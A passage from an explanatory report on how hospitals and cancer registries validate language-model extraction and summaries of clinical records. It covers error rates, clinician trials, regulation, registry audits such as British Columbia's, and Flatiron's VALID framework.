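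These error rates are a poor guide to current models, and they were higher because the hospital had used software to remove identifying details from the notes. Of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, 15 occurred where it filled the resulting gaps, including the false stroke diagnosis. A model reading the original notes would not encounter those gaps.

But the average score can be low even when there is a serious problem. The two omissions were unrelated to the removed text. At a rate of two such errors per 100 summaries, an emergency department that discharges 30,000 patients a year would have about 600 errors a year before anyone checked the summaries. A sample of 100 is too small to estimate the rate precisely, so a hospital would need to review many more summaries.

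Asgari and colleagues used a simpler scale that counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations under 18 set-ups, and doctors checked every sentence of the notes.

| Type of error | Sentences affected | Share that were major | Number that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in the note | 191 of 12,999 (1.47%) | 44% | 84 |
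| Omission from the transcript | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) | 16.7% | 286 |

An individual hallucination is more likely to lead to harm than an individual omission, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since one missing fact may take up several sentences of conversation. Even so, a hospital that checked only for hallucinations would miss a large share of the serious errors.

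The number of serious errors also depended heavily on the instructions. More detailed rules on style and on recording negative findings reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 when the model first extracted a list of facts from the conversation and then wrote the note from that list. A hospital that plans to build summaries from extracted variables should therefore test the summaries as well as the variables.

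Asgari and colleagues, who were developing their own product, report that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do. But they compared only their model's major errors with all the human errors in an earlier study, which found one error and four omissions per human-written note. If minor omissions are included, their two best set-ups left out about 3.4 and 2.2 sentences per note. That is still fewer than four, but the advantage is much smaller than their comparison suggests.

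### Tests with working clinicians

A doctor normally reads a draft before signing it, so the errors that reach patients are those the doctor fails to correct. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial of this process at a children's emergency department. Staff prepared discharge documents either from standard templates or by editing drafts from an open model. The analysis covered 117 of the 153 children.

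Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A wrong expansion can read like ordinary medical prose, which may be why doctors missed so many. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups, and reviewers found no serious discrepancies in the final medical records. With only 58 drafts, though, reviewers could find no serious errors even if the true rate were as high as about 5%.

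The time saved by editing a model's drafts is uncertain. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 physicians wrote documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster on average, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower, and they took longer over referrals. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 hospital doctors at Stanford used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries for ten weeks, with modest time savings, less burnout and low potential for harm.

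Wide use is weak evidence that a tool is accurate. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Belgian university hospital that answers questions from patients' records, hospital documents and medical literature. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations over five months, mostly to find information or prepare documents. The study did not measure the accuracy of the answers. Users sent less feedback once the assistant became routine, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

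Feedback has another weakness as a safety check: users can report only the errors they notice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. Their feedback included 46 reports of omissions and five of hallucinations. Physicians who had not read the whole chart could easily have missed other omissions.

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from a randomized trial in Kenya, although the tool tested there gave advice instead of extracting data. It checked each note as the clinician typed and flagged possible problems with the diagnosis or treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the trial, which included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, half of whom had the tool. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, reviewers who did not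 know which officers had used the tool judged that those who had used it wrote more complete notes and made better diagnoses and treatment plans.

However, patients in the group with the tool did no better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher quoted by NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre points out that many primary care patients recover with little treatment, so better decisions may hardly change their outcomes.

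The trial also can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. If the groups were about the same size, each had roughly 100 treatment failures. A simple calculation gives a range from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more, and the range would be wider after allowing for patients who shared a clinician. A hospital can't assume that better notes will lead to healthier patients. Showing that they do would require a trial with more patients or a group at higher risk.

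### When a miss and a false alarm have different costs

Some uses fall between research and treatment. A model might search radiology reports for patients who need another scan, or find candidates for a clinical trial, and a person would then review each flagged chart before anything happened to the patient. The right balance between missed patients and false alarms depends on the consequences of each.

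Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need a follow-up scan, and a hospital can run its model at either of two settings. A false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes to check, while a miss may delay a cancer diagnosis. The last two columns show the total harm from all errors, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is as bad as 1 false alarm | Cost if a miss is as bad as 50 |
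|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 10 | 45 | 55 | 545 |
| 98% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 2 | 135 | 137 | 235 |

The second setting has lower accuracy, 86.3% instead of 94.5%, but it is the better choice if a miss is worse than about 11 false alarms. If the model gives reliable probabilities, the hospital can set the cutoff directly:

flag the patient if the probability of needing a scan is above (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

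With a ratio of 50 to 1, this means flagging anyone with more than about a 2% chance of needing the scan. The calculation assumes that staff keep reading the alerts carefully. If most alerts are false, staff may start to dismiss them, which would undo some of the gain in sensitivity.

In trial matching, how much a missed patient matters depends on the trial. A heart failure study with thousands of possible participants can tolerate missing some, as the prescreening trial described earlier did. A study of a rare cancer may have only a handful of candidates in the whole health system, and each miss may also deny a patient access to a treatment. Wrongly flagging an ineligible patient matters little if staff recheck every criterion, but it becomes dangerous if nobody does and the trial drug could harm that patient, for example because of poor kidney function.

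Hospitals also need to measure both how often a tool's alerts are wrong and how often it misses a serious problem. According to epocrates, experts in the Kenyan trial reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and judged more than 90% of them safe and appropriate. To find the problems the tool missed, a hospital would have to check visits without an alert.

### Rules on clinical decision software

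Software that only fills a research database generally falls outside medical device law, because nobody intends to use it to treat a patient. That can change when a hospital shows the same output to clinicians.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, classifies software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Such software is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by an outside body.

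US law puts more weight on whether a professional can check the software's reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. To qualify for it, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information, and it must support the decisions of health professionals. It must also let them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

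None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy. A tool that links each recommendation to the relevant notes could plausibly meet the fourth even if some of its extracted values were wrong. The exemption therefore relies on doctors to check the basis of a recommendation, but doctors in the children's emergency department left 16 of 22 wrong abbreviation expansions uncorrected.

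## What evidence a cohort or registry needs first

When extracted data go only into a research database, the project team has to decide whether they are good enough. Published scores are only a rough guide. As McPhaul and colleagues point out, most evaluations take place under idealized conditions, while real reports vary between institutions and over time. Before anyone relies on the data, the team should be able to show:

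1. what the data are for, and how much error each variable can tolerate
2. how the model did on a random sample of local records that nobody used to write the prompts
3. how it did on each variable and in each important group of patients
4. how many values are impossible or out of sequence
5. whether the data reproduce a known result
6. whether all of this still holds after a change of model, prompt or note template

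Careful projects already check human abstractors in similar ways. *A Scalable Quality Assurance Process for Curating Oncology Electronic Health Records* (Lavery, Lepisto and colleagues, 2022) describes how four cancer centres tested their data form on difficult cases, ran programs to look for errors, compared entries with the source records and had charts abstracted twice.

### A purpose and a tolerable error for each variable

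A cancer registry must record some tumours, called reportable, and leave out others, such as most non-melanoma skin cancers. British Columbia's registry had a two-year backlog of pathology reports to sort. Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, who built the registry's language tools, say in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025) that "at least 99% accurate" would have been a poor goal because it did not reflect the reason for the project. The registry wanted to clear the backlog while staying about as accurate as its existing process. It decided to miss fewer than 2% of reportable tumours and keep false alarms as low as it could within that limit.

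Saving staff time was also part of the goal. In an example from Gondara and colleagues, registrars read 1,400 reports at a minute each, 400 of them false alarms. A better tool cuts the false alarms to 100 and highlights the sentences behind each decision, which halves the reading time per report. Total reading time falls from 1,400 minutes to 550. Fewer false alarms save 300 minutes and the highlighting saves another 550, so an accuracy score would not measure most of the benefit.

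A study team can work out the tolerable error from its planned analysis. Suppose it wants to compare death rates between patients with and without a condition that affects 10% of them, and will accept an estimated difference up to a tenth smaller than the true one. By the shrinkage rule described earlier, PPV and NPV must add up to at least 1.9. A model with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99%, compared with 95% in the earlier example.

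In *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data*, a framework from Flatiron, Estevez, Benedum and colleagues (2022) warn that a three-day margin of error for dates can be stricter than the clinical question requires, and a 90-day margin can be too loose to trust. They set no general threshold for accuracy. They mention a 2019 proposal that data for regulators should have a sensitivity above 85% and a PPV above 90%, but no empirical study supported those numbers. In a region with 10,000 new cancers, a model with exactly those scores would miss 1,500 and add about 940 false ones. The total would be about 6% too low, so registry staff would see little sign in the annual count of how many entries were missing or wrong.

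### A random local sample, kept apart from prompt writing

A team that measures accuracy on the records it used to write the prompts will get a score that is too high. Suppose it tries ten prompts on 50 charts, and each prompt is really 90% accurate. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 96% by luck. Prompts for the same variable usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. The team can avoid it by measuring accuracy on records that nobody looks at until the prompts are final.

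Those records must also resemble the ones the model will read in practice, as British Columbia's registry learned from its first model. The registry's older software, eMaRC, searches pathology reports for cancer terms and flags about 127,000 a year as reportable, of which about 38,000 are false alarms. The registry trained the model to filter out these false alarms. On 8,000 reports set aside for testing, the model correctly identified 98% of the reportable tumours and 90% of the false alarms, so the registry put it into use.

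Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, then audited the model on a random sample of incoming reports. Registrars classified each report without knowing the model's answer. The model was right about only 85% of reportable tumours and 70% of the others. If registrars had let it discard reports, it would have dropped more than 13,000 of the roughly 89,000 reportable ones each year, instead of the about 1,800 expected from the test.

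The test set was large, but it came from a collection with an unrealistic mix of reports. To cover every kind of non-reportable tumour, staff had included far more of the rare kinds than the registry normally receives. The model's cutoffs had been tuned on the same collection and did not work on the reports the registry actually receives. A larger test set drawn in the same way would have given the same misleading result.

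BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research* describes what appears to be the same model. It followed the questions a registrar would ask, and the registry piloted it from September to November 2022. Deployment was quick because the staff understood how the model reached its decisions and trusted it, but it performed badly on the real feed.

Checking a sample of records can also reveal faults in the software that supplies them. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025), researchers checked health record data in several waves, starting with a cautious sample because they knew nothing about the data's quality. They discovered that the extraction program expected vital signs at every visit. They also recovered 48 of 177 missing components (27%) of a health score. They used what they learned in the first wave to choose more informative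 patients for the next.

### How many records to check

The same accuracy score can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the size of the sample.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval | Errors per 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% | about 10 to 135 |
| 480 of 500 | 96% | 94% to 97% | about 25 to 60 |

A team that needs 95% accuracy can't tell from the first result whether its model easily meets the target or gets more than one value in eight wrong, and even the second result leaves some doubt.

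Sensitivity is harder to measure because only patients who have the condition count toward it. If 10% of patients have the condition, a random sample of 500 contains about 50 cases, and the interval for sensitivity is as wide as in the first row. If 2% have it, the sample contains only about ten cases, and a model that found all ten could still have a true sensitivity as low as 72%. The team would have to read about 2,500 random charts to get 50 cases, or use a weighted sample like the one Tang and colleagues recommend.

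British Columbia's registry chose its sample size with a formula from clinical trials:

number of reports = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.96) / margin)² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The margin, which is the largest acceptable difference between the model and the registrars, was 2 percentage points, and the registry expected its registrars to be 98% accurate. With a significance level of 5% and a 97.5% chance of confirming that the two are equivalent if they really are, the required sample is 1,506 reports.

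The formula is for trials that compare two separate groups. But the model and the registrars read the same reports, so the number of reports needed depends on how often they disagree. The registrars' answers also served as the reference standard, with the weaknesses described earlier.

Auditing 1,506 reports at a minute each takes about 25 hours. Reading that many whole charts at an hour each would take one person most of a year, which helps explain why studies of whole records often rely on 100 patients or fewer. A registry with many variables may have to save its largest samples for the most important ones.

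### Results for each variable and patient group

The heart registry study showed why a team needs a separate score for every variable. The team also needs separate scores for different groups of patients.

Estevez and colleagues give a made-up example of a model that identifies patients whose cancer has spread, with sensitivity and specificity both above 90%. Its sensitivity is 5% higher for Black patients than for White patients, but its PPV is 5% lower. The model therefore misses a smaller share of the Black patients who belong in the cohort, but a larger share of the Black patients it selects don't belong there. A team that checked only sensitivity would conclude that the model worked better for Black patients.

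They recommend choosing the patient groups and the acceptable error rates before seeing any results. Besides race and sex, useful ways to group patients include treatment, cancer stage and year of diagnosis. Grouping by year can show whether a change in how doctors write has affected accuracy. They also suggest comparing the patients the model misclassified with those it classified correctly. If the misclassified patients died sooner, for example, the errors may bias a survival analysis.

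British Columbia's registry compared results across patient groups for the models that replaced the one that failed. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new models caught 98% of reportable tumours in both White and non-White patients, 98% in women and 97% in men. The records did not include ethnicity, so the researchers used software to estimate it from patients' names. About 11% of the 11,576 reports belonged to patients classed as non-White. That was too few to divide into smaller groups, so the combined figure could hide a problem in one community.

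Most projects have much smaller samples. In a validation sample of 500 patients, a group that makes up 11% has 55 members, too few to detect a five-point difference. The team can sample more patients from the groups its study depends on, or state that it doesn't know how accurate the model is for those groups.

### Impossible values and sequences

People can check only a sample of records, but software can check every record for values that can't be right, such as a death before the diagnosis or a tumour size of 400 cm. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* separates checking that an extracted value has the expected format from checking that a calculated value follows its specification. It also separates tests against a hospital's own definitions from tests against outside standards.

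These checks are easy to run, and they catch problems that scores for single variables miss, such as the out-of-order events that Cohen warns about. But a date that is a month off will still pass if the order is right, so a low failure rate is only weak evidence of accuracy.

A failed check doesn't show where the error came from, because the doctor may have written the wrong date in the note. Deleting patients whose data fail a check can also bias a study, because those patients may be sicker than the ones who remain.

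### VALID and the rerun of a known analysis

The most developed set of tests for extracted data is VALID, which Flatiron designed for cancer datasets. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, proposed it, and a journal published it in March 2026. According to Flatiron Health's *Ensuring reliability of curated EHR-derived data* (2026), it has three parts:

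- **Accuracy of each variable.** Flatiron compares the model with expert abstractors, which shows how far it falls short of a trained person.
- **Verification checks.** Software searches the whole dataset for contradictions and implausible values.
- **Replication.** Analysts run the same analysis on the model's data and on data that people abstracted, or compare the results with an outside source.

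The framework also breaks the accuracy scores down by demographic group.

Flatiron has applied VALID to prostate cancer in two countries. The US accuracy scores described earlier came from the first part of VALID. For the verification check, Ward and colleagues counted patients who had received more than one line of therapy after their cancer had spread but while it still responded to hormone treatment. That should be fairly uncommon, because doctors usually change drugs once the cancer stops responding. The share of such patients was 3.3% higher in the model's data than in the abstractors', perhaps because the model sometimes split one line of therapy into two.

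The replication, described earlier, compared median survival. In the larger treatment group, the two versions' medians differed by less than a month, which would rarely matter to a researcher. In the smaller group, the medians were nearly identical, but this could partly be luck, because the 95% confidence interval for the median in the model's data ran from 13.9 to 17.2 months.

The UK dataset is smaller, with 13,901 patients. In *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model (LLM)-/Machine Learning (ML)-Extracted*, Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues had two people abstract the records of 587 patients. When dates up to 30 days apart counted as a match, the model's F1 score was within 2.6 percentage points of the abstractors' for the date of first diagnosis and within 2.3 points for the date when the cancer spread.

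The verification check compared how often patients had surgery to remove the prostate, which doctors seldom perform once the cancer has spread. In the model's data, the rate was 0.3% among patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis and 15.2% among those whose cancer spread later, as expected. If the model had often confused the two groups, the first figure would have been much higher.

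| UK replication | Model's data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival, patients given newer hormone-blocking drugs | 44.8 months | 42.3 months (abstractors) |
| Median survival, patients given taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 months | 37.0 months (abstractors) |
| One-year survival, stage III | 98.9% | 97.7% (national registry) |
| One-year survival, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3% (national registry) |
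| Cancer had spread at diagnosis, 2021 | 18.6% | 16.4% (national registry) |
| Prostate removed, 2021 | 15.6% | 14.6% (national registry) |

The registry comparisons are especially useful because they don't depend on Flatiron's abstractors or rules. The largest gap is in the share of patients whose cancer had already spread, which was about 13% higher in the model's data. The model may have recorded some cancers as more advanced than they were, but Flatiron's hospitals may also treat a larger share of advanced cases than hospitals nationwide. Separating these explanations requires comparing the model's data with abstractors' data on the same patients.

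Flatiron wrote the framework, ran the tests and sells this kind of data. Cohen writes that the framework is meant partly to assure clients. The published figures are specific enough to be useful, but a customer should still want an outsider to repeat some of the tests.

### Why one successful replication is not enough

Sondhi objects that researchers can't use VALID to determine whether the effect they estimate from the data will be right. Data can pass a replication and still give a wrong answer. Suppose 500 patients took one drug and 500 took another, and 20% of the first group and 30% of the second died. The model records the wrong drug for 100 patients in each group, chosen at random.

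| | True data | Model's data |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 25% | 25% |
| Deaths on the first drug | 20% | 22% |
| Deaths on the second drug | 30% | 28% |
| Difference between the drugs | 10 points | 6 points |

Overall survival matches exactly because the errors didn't change who died, but the measured difference between the drugs is 40% smaller than the true one. Flatiron's replications were stricter than a check of overall survival because they looked at patients on particular drugs. In this example, a check like Flatiron's would find 22% instead of 20%, which could easily be dismissed as chance.

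Sondhi also notes that verification checks can reveal errors but can't adjust a result to account for them. A customer with a different question can't repeat the replication without the supplier's hand-abstracted records, so Sondhi wants suppliers to publish the calibration summaries described earlier.

Estevez and colleagues at Flatiron had already accepted part of this argument in their 2022 framework. They wrote that the usual accuracy measures can't show how errors in several variables interact, and recommended replicating a varied set of analyses instead of just one. They presented replication as the best way to find out how much accuracy a given use requires.

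Sondhi's correction can't cover a cohort selected with an extracted variable, but a replication can. A customer buying data for an important study could therefore ask the supplier to run the planned analysis, or a very similar one, on patients with both kinds of data.

### New hospitals, new models and new note templates

A validation result applies to one system reading one hospital's notes. The Netherlands' national cancer registry tested automatic extraction in four hospitals before relying on it, even though the system used database queries instead of a language model. According to *Real-time data in cancer registries*, registrars, blood specialists and researchers compared the output with the registry or the original records for two blood cancers, lung cancer and breast cancer.

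The best evidence on moving a language tool between registries comes from Canada. In *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*, Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on British Columbia pathology reports and trained it further on reports from Newfoundland and Labrador. They paired it with a second medical model, also trained on the local reports, and counted a report as cancer if either model did. Of roughly 4,400 cancer reports in the test set, the pair missed 24, while the individual models missed 48 and 54.

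The model with the British Columbia training was the one that missed 54 cancers, so that training did not lead to fewer missed cancers. The two models used different sections of each report, so the comparison is imperfect. Simkin and colleagues did not test the British Columbia model before its local training, so the study shows that local adaptation can work but not how much accuracy a registry would lose without it.

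Results from Kentucky also support using local data. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that the state's registry trained on its own reports and tested on a sample that matched its incoming feed. The classifier had a false-positive rate of 9.7% and a false-negative rate of 0.3%. The researchers saw differences between reports from Kentucky and Seattle, but privacy rules limited how closely they could compare the two.

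A zero-shot system needs no local training, but people wrote its prompts with particular notes in mind. Gondara and colleagues advise hospitals that buy such a tool to demand proof that it works on data like their own. They also suggest that hospitals find out whether they can audit it easily and whether the supplier can update it when the notes change.

The model also needs retesting after changes within one hospital. In their review of extraction methods, Chen and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the model, the prompt and the output format for every run. After any change, the team reruns a fixed set of records and compares the new answers with the old ones. It then tries the new version on a small share of the work and keeps the old version ready in case of problems.

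Switching to a better model can also create a false trend in a registry's case counts. If sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% with the switch, the recorded number of cases will rise by 12.5%, even if the disease is no more common. To prevent this, the registry could run the new model on its older records or correct each year's count for the error rate of the model used that year.

A change in the notes is harder to spot because the data team may not hear about it. British Columbia's registry therefore spreads its audit over the year, checking about 126 reports a month, of which about 82 should be reportable. If sensitivity dropped from 98% to 85%, as it did with the first model, expected misses would rise from about two a month to 12, and staff would notice quickly. A drop to 96% would add only one or two misses a month, so it would show up only in the full year's results.

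### A registry that went ahead and a hospital that stopped

After the failed audit, British Columbia's registry drew 40,000 new training reports at random and replaced its complicated model with two simpler ones. It treats a report as reportable if either model flags it. On test reports from 2021, 2022 and 2023, the pair caught 98% of reportable tumours each year and correctly rejected 89% to 95% of the non-reportable reports. The two models passed a second audit, and the registry has used them since January 2024.

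At those rates, registrars read roughly 35,000 fewer false alarms each year. The models still miss about 1,800 reportable reports, but the number of missed patients should be lower because many patients have more than one report. The models receive only the reports that eMaRC has flagged, and eMaRC itself misses up to 1% of reportable tumours. The audit can't detect those misses because it sampled only flagged reports.

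This is good evidence for the registry's audit process but weak evidence about zero-shot extraction, because the models were trained on 40,000 labelled examples and make only one yes-or-no classification per document. Without that training, one of them detected only 2% of the reportable tumours from 2021. That model was small and designed for further training, so current language models that follow written instructions would probably do much better.

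By contrast, Nebraska Medicine, a health system in Omaha, shelved an AI cancer registry tool whose accuracy peaked near 80%, as Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed*. The health system is otherwise open to AI. *How Nebraska Medicine is using AI to build instead of buy*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how it develops its own tools using models from large AI companies.

Dropping the tool was reasonable if registrars would have had to recheck everything. If a tool fills in 50 variables per patient and gets 80% of them right, ten are wrong, and a registrar who doesn't know which ten must check all 50. The result is not unusual, since the better models in the North Carolina study had F1 scores of around 0.8 on several registry variables.

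A tool that averages 80% accuracy can still get some variables right nearly every time, as the one in the heart registry study did. When a project misses its overall target, Gondara and colleagues suggest automating only the variables or reports that the tool handles well and leaving the rest to people. Whether that would have been worthwhile in Nebraska depends on how much registrar time the reliable variables take, because easy variables are often quick to enter by hand.

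The two decisions are consistent. British Columbia required its tool to capture 98% of reportable tumours because its registrars were roughly that accurate, and a tool with 80% accuracy would have failed there as well.

### What regulators and registry bodies ask for

The FDA's final 2024 guidance on health record data leaves researchers to justify the accuracy they need. OHDSI (2023), an international network of health records researchers, read the draft guidance as letting researchers either check the source record of every case or estimate how often their method is wrong and account for those errors.

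The first option can't recover patients the method missed, and the OHDSI presentation questioned how researchers would carry out the second. According to Estevez and colleagues, the draft also encouraged researchers who use AI on unstructured notes to report details of the model and its validation.

Registry bodies' rules on complete and timely reporting apply whether people or software do the work. Health Catalyst, a company that sells registry technology, says that accredited US cancer programs had to reach a 90% submission rate by the end of 2024. A hospital could meet that requirement with inaccurate records. *Artificial Intelligence Resources for Central Registries*, from the North American association of cancer registries (NAACCR), points members to material on good practice, risk assessment and available products. It is meant to inform their decisions rather than set a pass mark.

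Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models in health care, make it easier to see how researchers got their results. Following them doesn't guarantee good data, since a fully reported study can still find that the model performs badly. For extraction studies, Chen and colleagues recommend testing at an outside site, giving confidence intervals, and never splitting a patient's records between the development and test sets. They also recommend counting errors separately for known difficulties such as negation, uncertainty and the order of events.

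Without an agreed pass mark, many registries are cautious about large language models. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* lists the main obstacles as strict privacy rules, a shortage of computing hardware and the lack of validation methods that work at scale. Open models that run on a hospital's own computers, like the one in the Hungarian pathology study, reduce the privacy problem, but the hospital still has to buy the hardware and pay people to read enough charts to measure the errors.
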